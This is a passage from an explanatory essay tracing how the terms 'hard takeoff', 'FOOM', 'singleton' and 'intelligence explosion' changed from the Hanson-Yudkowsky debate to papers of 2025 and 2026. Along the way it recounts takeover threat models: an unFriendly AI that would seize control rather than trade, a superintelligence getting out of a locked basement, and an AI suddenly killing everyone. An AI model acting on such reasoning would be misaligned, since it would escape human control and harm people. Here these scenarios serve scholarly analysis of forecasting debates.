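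### Whether AI has a winner

On 29 November Hanson published "Total Tech Wars", partly in reply to Shulman. He argued that people could treat any important technology as a war. If one side believes the other will stop at nothing, it will stop sharing and put everything into winning, which forces the other side to do the same and so makes the belief true. Most rivalry takes place peacefully, within a system of property and law, so Hanson wanted a reason beyond the size of the prize to think AI or emulation would be different.

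Yudkowsky disliked the phrase, which he thought might itself provoke violence, and preferred "winner take all". He replied that technology could have any of three shapes:

- **Smooth.** Nobody gets far ahead, even if the participants share nothing.
- **Steep.** A participant that keeps its improvements secret can pull away through compound growth, but if everyone shares, nobody can.
- **With cliffs.** Sharing doesn't prevent a winner. One more discovery can give a participant the option of taking over, or the participant can follow everyone else's published work while keeping its own secret.

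Expectations can decide the outcome, as Hanson feared, only on a steep landscape. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology on that landscape and AI on the one with cliffs. He also argued that an unFriendly AI that alone had nanotechnology would take over rather than trade. In his made-up example, trading is worth 10 units to the AI and taking over is worth 1,000. The example assumes that the AI already has a decisive lead, and Hanson was questioning whether it would get one.

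Hanson replied that claiming AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology required a "damn good additional argument". He thought Yudkowsky's idea of a technology landscape might provide one, but he hadn't seen that argument yet.

In "Singletons Rule OK", published the next day, Yudkowsky tried to work out why Hanson resisted the conclusion so strongly. He borrowed Bostrom's term "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A superintelligence that kept nanotechnology to itself would be one, and so would a world government made up of many states. Whether a technology would let someone become a singleton is a question of fact, and what the singleton then does depends on its goals.

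Yudkowsky found a future without any singleton abhorrent because he expected its inhabitants to waste most of their resources on defence and on grabbing more. If AI couldn't improve itself quickly enough to take over, he would try to have uploads set up a shared system under majority control. So he and Hanson also hoped for different outcomes. Hanson wanted firms to depend on each other and seek profits in peace, while Yudkowsky thought the competition would end badly without some global safeguard.

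Hanson titled a post in the concluding part of the ebook "What Core Argument?" He and Yudkowsky returned to the same themes in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence as an open problem and described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain leads to a smaller one and life goes on much as it does now. In an "intelligence combustion", which he roughly attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it, a single AI contributes only a tiny part of progress in computer science. Most of the progress comes from the world economy, which gradually speeds up until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI able to keep improving itself does so almost entirely on its own.

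He explained the last of these with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, but 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. The reaction needed these late neutrons to keep going, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like a reactor that depends on late neutrons, and its rivals have time to catch up, whereas an AI that needs only better software or more time on existing computers can improve without that delay.

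Yudkowsky cautioned that his three outcomes were points on a scale that combines several things that might vary independently. He also wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to make a general AI better at solving problems, either by giving it more resources or by improving its algorithms.

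## How later glossaries changed the meanings

After 2008, readers could look up the takeoff words in a glossary instead of working out their meaning from old posts. A glossary entry is good evidence of how its editors understood a word, but weaker evidence of what the first users meant. The first users' texts survive, so readers can check the entries against the original definitions.

### One definition for "hard takeoff" and FOOM

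The LessWrong Wiki entry on AI takeoff defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff as one that takes "minutes, days, or months". It describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, also called an AI going "FOOM".

The wiki's "months" is longer than any earlier definition allowed. Vinge's upper limit was about 100 hours and Yudkowsky's was weeks, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had classed a change that took months as slow. The wiki's version finally gives a six-month takeoff a name, but readers who apply it to the older texts will think those texts describe a slower change than they do.

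The wiki's editors took "local" from the 2008 definition of FOOM, whose wording they followed closely. Vinge's hard takeoff did not have to be local, so the scenario he ranked highest in 1998, which was very hard but distributed, doesn't fit the wiki's definition. The entry's closest match to Vinge's condition about warning is "abrupt", which is weaker because a change can be abrupt even if everyone has expected it for years. The editors also associate a hard takeoff with an AI rising "without human control", but Yudkowsky had proposed his "controlled ascent" in 2001 for a hard takeoff that had already begun.

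The entry defines takeoff as something that happens to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, "probably through Recursive self-improvement". That leaves out Vinge's routes through networks and enhanced people. Yet the entry lists biological enhancement among the ways to a soft takeoff, which may be a remnant of the wider sense. It also lists whole brain emulation there, although Hanson had used "foom" in the title of his emulation scenario and Shulman had argued that emulation could let one project win. The entry suggests that a takeoff might be soft because the software needs more computing power than the hardware can supply, or because the AI has to learn from real events that happen at their usual speed. More had made a similar point about waiting for experiments in 1998.

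On 26 July 2011, a reader asked what the letters in "FOOM" stood for, on the discussion page of the wiki's article about the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. The reader had assumed that it was an acronym, and complained that everyone in the debate used it as if its meaning were common knowledge. Another editor answered the same day that it was shorthand for "a hard takeoff intelligence explosion", and changed the wiki's FOOM link to point to the article on the intelligence explosion. The answer combined three terms from three periods. Good's "intelligence explosion" had no time limit and did not require one machine to outgrow all the others.

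Editors later rewrote the takeoff entry. In the Alignment Forum version, takeoff begins at a threshold, often taken to be human level, and ends when an AGI is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". Under this definition, an AI that became superintelligent in a locked basement would have completed its takeoff only if it could get out or influence the world from inside. "Soft" and "hard" are other words for "slow" and "fast". "AI FOOM" is a casual name for takeoff in general, so it no longer implies speed or a single winner, and even a thirty-year takeoff could be called a FOOM.

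### Did Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil prefer a soft takeoff?

According to the older wiki entry, the earlier writers Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil considered a soft takeoff preferable because it would be "both safer and easier to engineer".

This is half right for Vinge. He told More in 1998 that a soft takeoff would be much safer, and in 2005 he found it easier to be hopeful about one. The claim that it is "easier to engineer" is harder to support. In 1993 Vinge called intelligence amplification a much easier road than pure AI, but he was comparing routes rather than takeoff speeds, and he thought amplification might end in an explosion.

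The entry links to Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* but doesn't quote either man. Vinge gave these two forecasts as examples of soft takeoff in 2005, and an editor may have turned his classification of the forecasts into a statement of the men's preferences. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists both among the early authors who used differential equations to model how an intelligence explosion would unfold, but a person can predict a gradual change without preferring it. The claim about their preferences needs support from a passage in their books before anyone repeats it.

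### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration alone. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. AI Impacts, a research group, said these definitions seemed to match common usage, but they differ from the older usage in several ways. The table applies four sets of definitions to transitions of different lengths and leaves out their other conditions, such as warning and location.

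| Length of transition | Vinge, 2005 | Yudkowsky's FOOM, 2008 | Older wiki entry | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | Hard | FOOM | Hard | Fast |
| Three weeks | No name | FOOM | Hard | Between fast and moderate |
| Six months | No name | No name | Hard | Moderate |
| Five years | Soft | Not a FOOM | Soft | Moderate |
| Thirty years | Soft | Not a FOOM | Soft | Slow |

Most takeoffs that Vinge would call soft are therefore not slow by Bostrom's definition. A reader who treats "soft" and "slow" as synonyms could mistake a forecast of a five-year takeoff for a forecast of one lasting several decades.

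Bostrom dealt with the cause separately. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on his book, he modelled the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls. Hanson's 1998 objection that people make the easiest improvements first is a claim that recalcitrance rises. The effort can also come from human researchers, so the equation doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself.

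Where a takeoff happens also became separate from how fast it is. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* takes its takeoff speeds from Bostrom's book, but separately defines a "singleton", which has no opponents, and a "multipolar outcome", in which no single agent controls most resources. A fast takeoff could in principle lead to either. AI Impacts also noted that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous, so two people could use Bostrom's durations and still disagree about when a takeoff began or ended.

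### Christiano's "slow takeoff"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano again defined takeoff partly by where it happens. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) begins with a long-running disagreement about whether AGI will look like a breakthrough within a small group, which he calls a fast takeoff, or a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Clemmensen's "spike" and "swell" had combined speed and the size of the group in the same way twenty years earlier.

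Under the test Christiano then proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected output to double within eight years before it first doubled within two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the later dispute. That is growth of nearly 3 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent for a four-year doubling and 100 per cent for a one-year doubling. The test therefore depends on whether the economy passes through an intermediate stage of growth.

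The test doesn't limit how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. Suppose AI systems weaker than people double world output in four years, and then one system reaches human level and becomes superintelligent 90 hours later. The takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, because the four-year doubling came first, but 90 hours is far too short for Vinge's soft takeoff. It isn't quite his hard takeoff either, because that would come without obvious precursors, and four years of extraordinary growth are an obvious precursor.

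Smooth growth can also become very fast. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, with successive doublings taking eight, four, two and one years, the takeoff counts as slow. In the next year, output doubles ten more times, growing roughly a thousandfold. Real production would hit physical limits long before then, but a test of the early stages sets no limit on later growth.

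People also disagree about whether a "slow" takeoff would arrive sooner. Christiano wrote that in his scenario AI has a larger and earlier impact on the world. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, discusses the resulting confusion. Its writer had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but later came to expect a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, and also accepts "soft" and "hard", partly because they have a longer history. But Vinge used "soft" for a transition that took years, so a reader who takes it to mean "smooth" will misunderstand his 2005 talk.

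### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage on 14 September 2021, in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He called the claim that a slow takeoff means an earlier impact "disingenuous". People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one. The effects come earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about when that will be. For example, one person might expect superintelligence in 2030 with no large effects before it, while another might expect it in 2045 with large effects from 2040. The second person expects a slow takeoff, but expects the large effects ten years later than the first person does.

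Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth. He argued that world output tends to stay on its trend, partly because regulators and other institutions slow the use of new technology. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if the delay comes from other steps.

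If he is right, the test can also misclassify a gradual takeoff as fast. AI might improve gradually for ten years while regulation kept it out of most of the economy, and then take over. This would count as a fast takeoff because output would not have doubled in four years beforehand.

Yudkowsky argued that a small difference in technology can make an enormous difference in effect, even though every breakthrough has precursors. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so. He thought chimpanzees and humans were the clearest example. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI developers look for usefulness directly and would find such improvements early. The comparison with humans is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless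 AI research has gaps of its own that nobody is trying to fill. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### The 2008 debate in later accounts

Yudkowsky also complained in the 2021 discussion that people treat any concrete scenario he describes, such as an AI that redesigns itself in secret, as the "lynchpin" of his whole view. This fits his 2008 posts, which gave other reasons besides recursive self-improvement to expect a FOOM. Four days after the discussion, he added that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for to Hanson. This corrected his forecast but didn't change what he had meant by "FOOM".

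According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, he now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement gets going. The site therefore doesn't make self-improvement a condition of a hard takeoff. It treats FOOM as roughly a synonym for hard takeoff and suggests that the word may imitate the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume.

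The same article describes the disagreement with Hanson briefly and fairly, since its editors note that both men eventually expected very fast change. Astral Codex Ten's version is less accurate, although its writer followed the debate as it happened. In that version, Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with inventions building on each other over decades or centuries. Hanson used those revolutions as evidence in 2008, but he expected the next transition to take a few years at most. The retelling presents the dispute as one about speed, when it was mainly about where the change would happen.

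The blog also gives Yudkowsky's takeoff a much longer timescale than his own definition does. In its account, the takeoff could last "between a few hours and a few years", depending on where one starts measuring. The choice of starting point may explain part of the difference, since a longer span could include the work before the FOOM.

### What the words mean in 2025 and 2026

Much recent writing uses "intelligence explosion" where people in 2008 might have said "hard takeoff". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has separate headings for an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. This makes it easier to distinguish rapid improvement in AI from rapid change in the physical world, both of which Vinge's "transition" had covered.

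The most prominent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, which never uses "takeoff" or "FOOM". It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good's paper is the first item in the reference list, but the time limit is the 2026 paper's own addition. The co-authors of the 2026 paper include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios under a headline about AI pioneers warning of an "intelligence explosion".

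The old threshold argument appears in this paper as a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. The paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but one uncertainty range runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so the evidence doesn't exclude a fizzle.

The old labels fit their illustration poorly. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. Bostrom would call 17 months moderate. If the same series continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into about the next seven weeks. That can't happen in reality, and Chan and colleagues say that such models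 break down at the extreme. Still, the label in this calculation depends on when the clock starts, as it did for "Blood Music".

The definition no longer specifies how much warning there is or where the explosion happens. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, because an intelligence explosion could otherwise begin without outsiders noticing. They worry that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but they also consider that the technology might spread and keep rivals in balance. They treat what Yudkowsky had included in the meaning of "FOOM" as a possible result that needs its own evidence.

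"Intelligence explosion" is now acquiring several meanings of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as one in which AI's contribution to AI research keeps accelerating progress without more computing power or human researchers. This definition specifies a cause but no speed, so a self-sustaining loop that took fifty years to matter would qualify. Chan and colleagues also require years of progress to fit into months. Ord points out that many recent models describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which produces more machine labour without making any machine more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion".

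The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has also widened. Ord credits the term to Yudkowsky's 2001 work, but also applies it to cases that bear little resemblance to Yudkowsky's seed AI, including those where people do almost all the research, where an AI builds a separate successor, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

"Takeoff" is still in use. Ord's references include the "Takeoff Forecast" of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, and AISafety.info still defines a hard takeoff as a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, with a soft takeoff as its opposite. That definition keeps the speed and suddenness but drops the limit of hours or days. Newer titles tend to favour "intelligence explosion". For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project whose title includes *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen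 in 2027 After All*.

The takeoff terms originally qualified the word "singularity". According to AISafety.info, people in AI alignment no longer use that word much because it has meant too many things. Ord uses it only for a point where a mathematical model's curve becomes vertical, and doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity.
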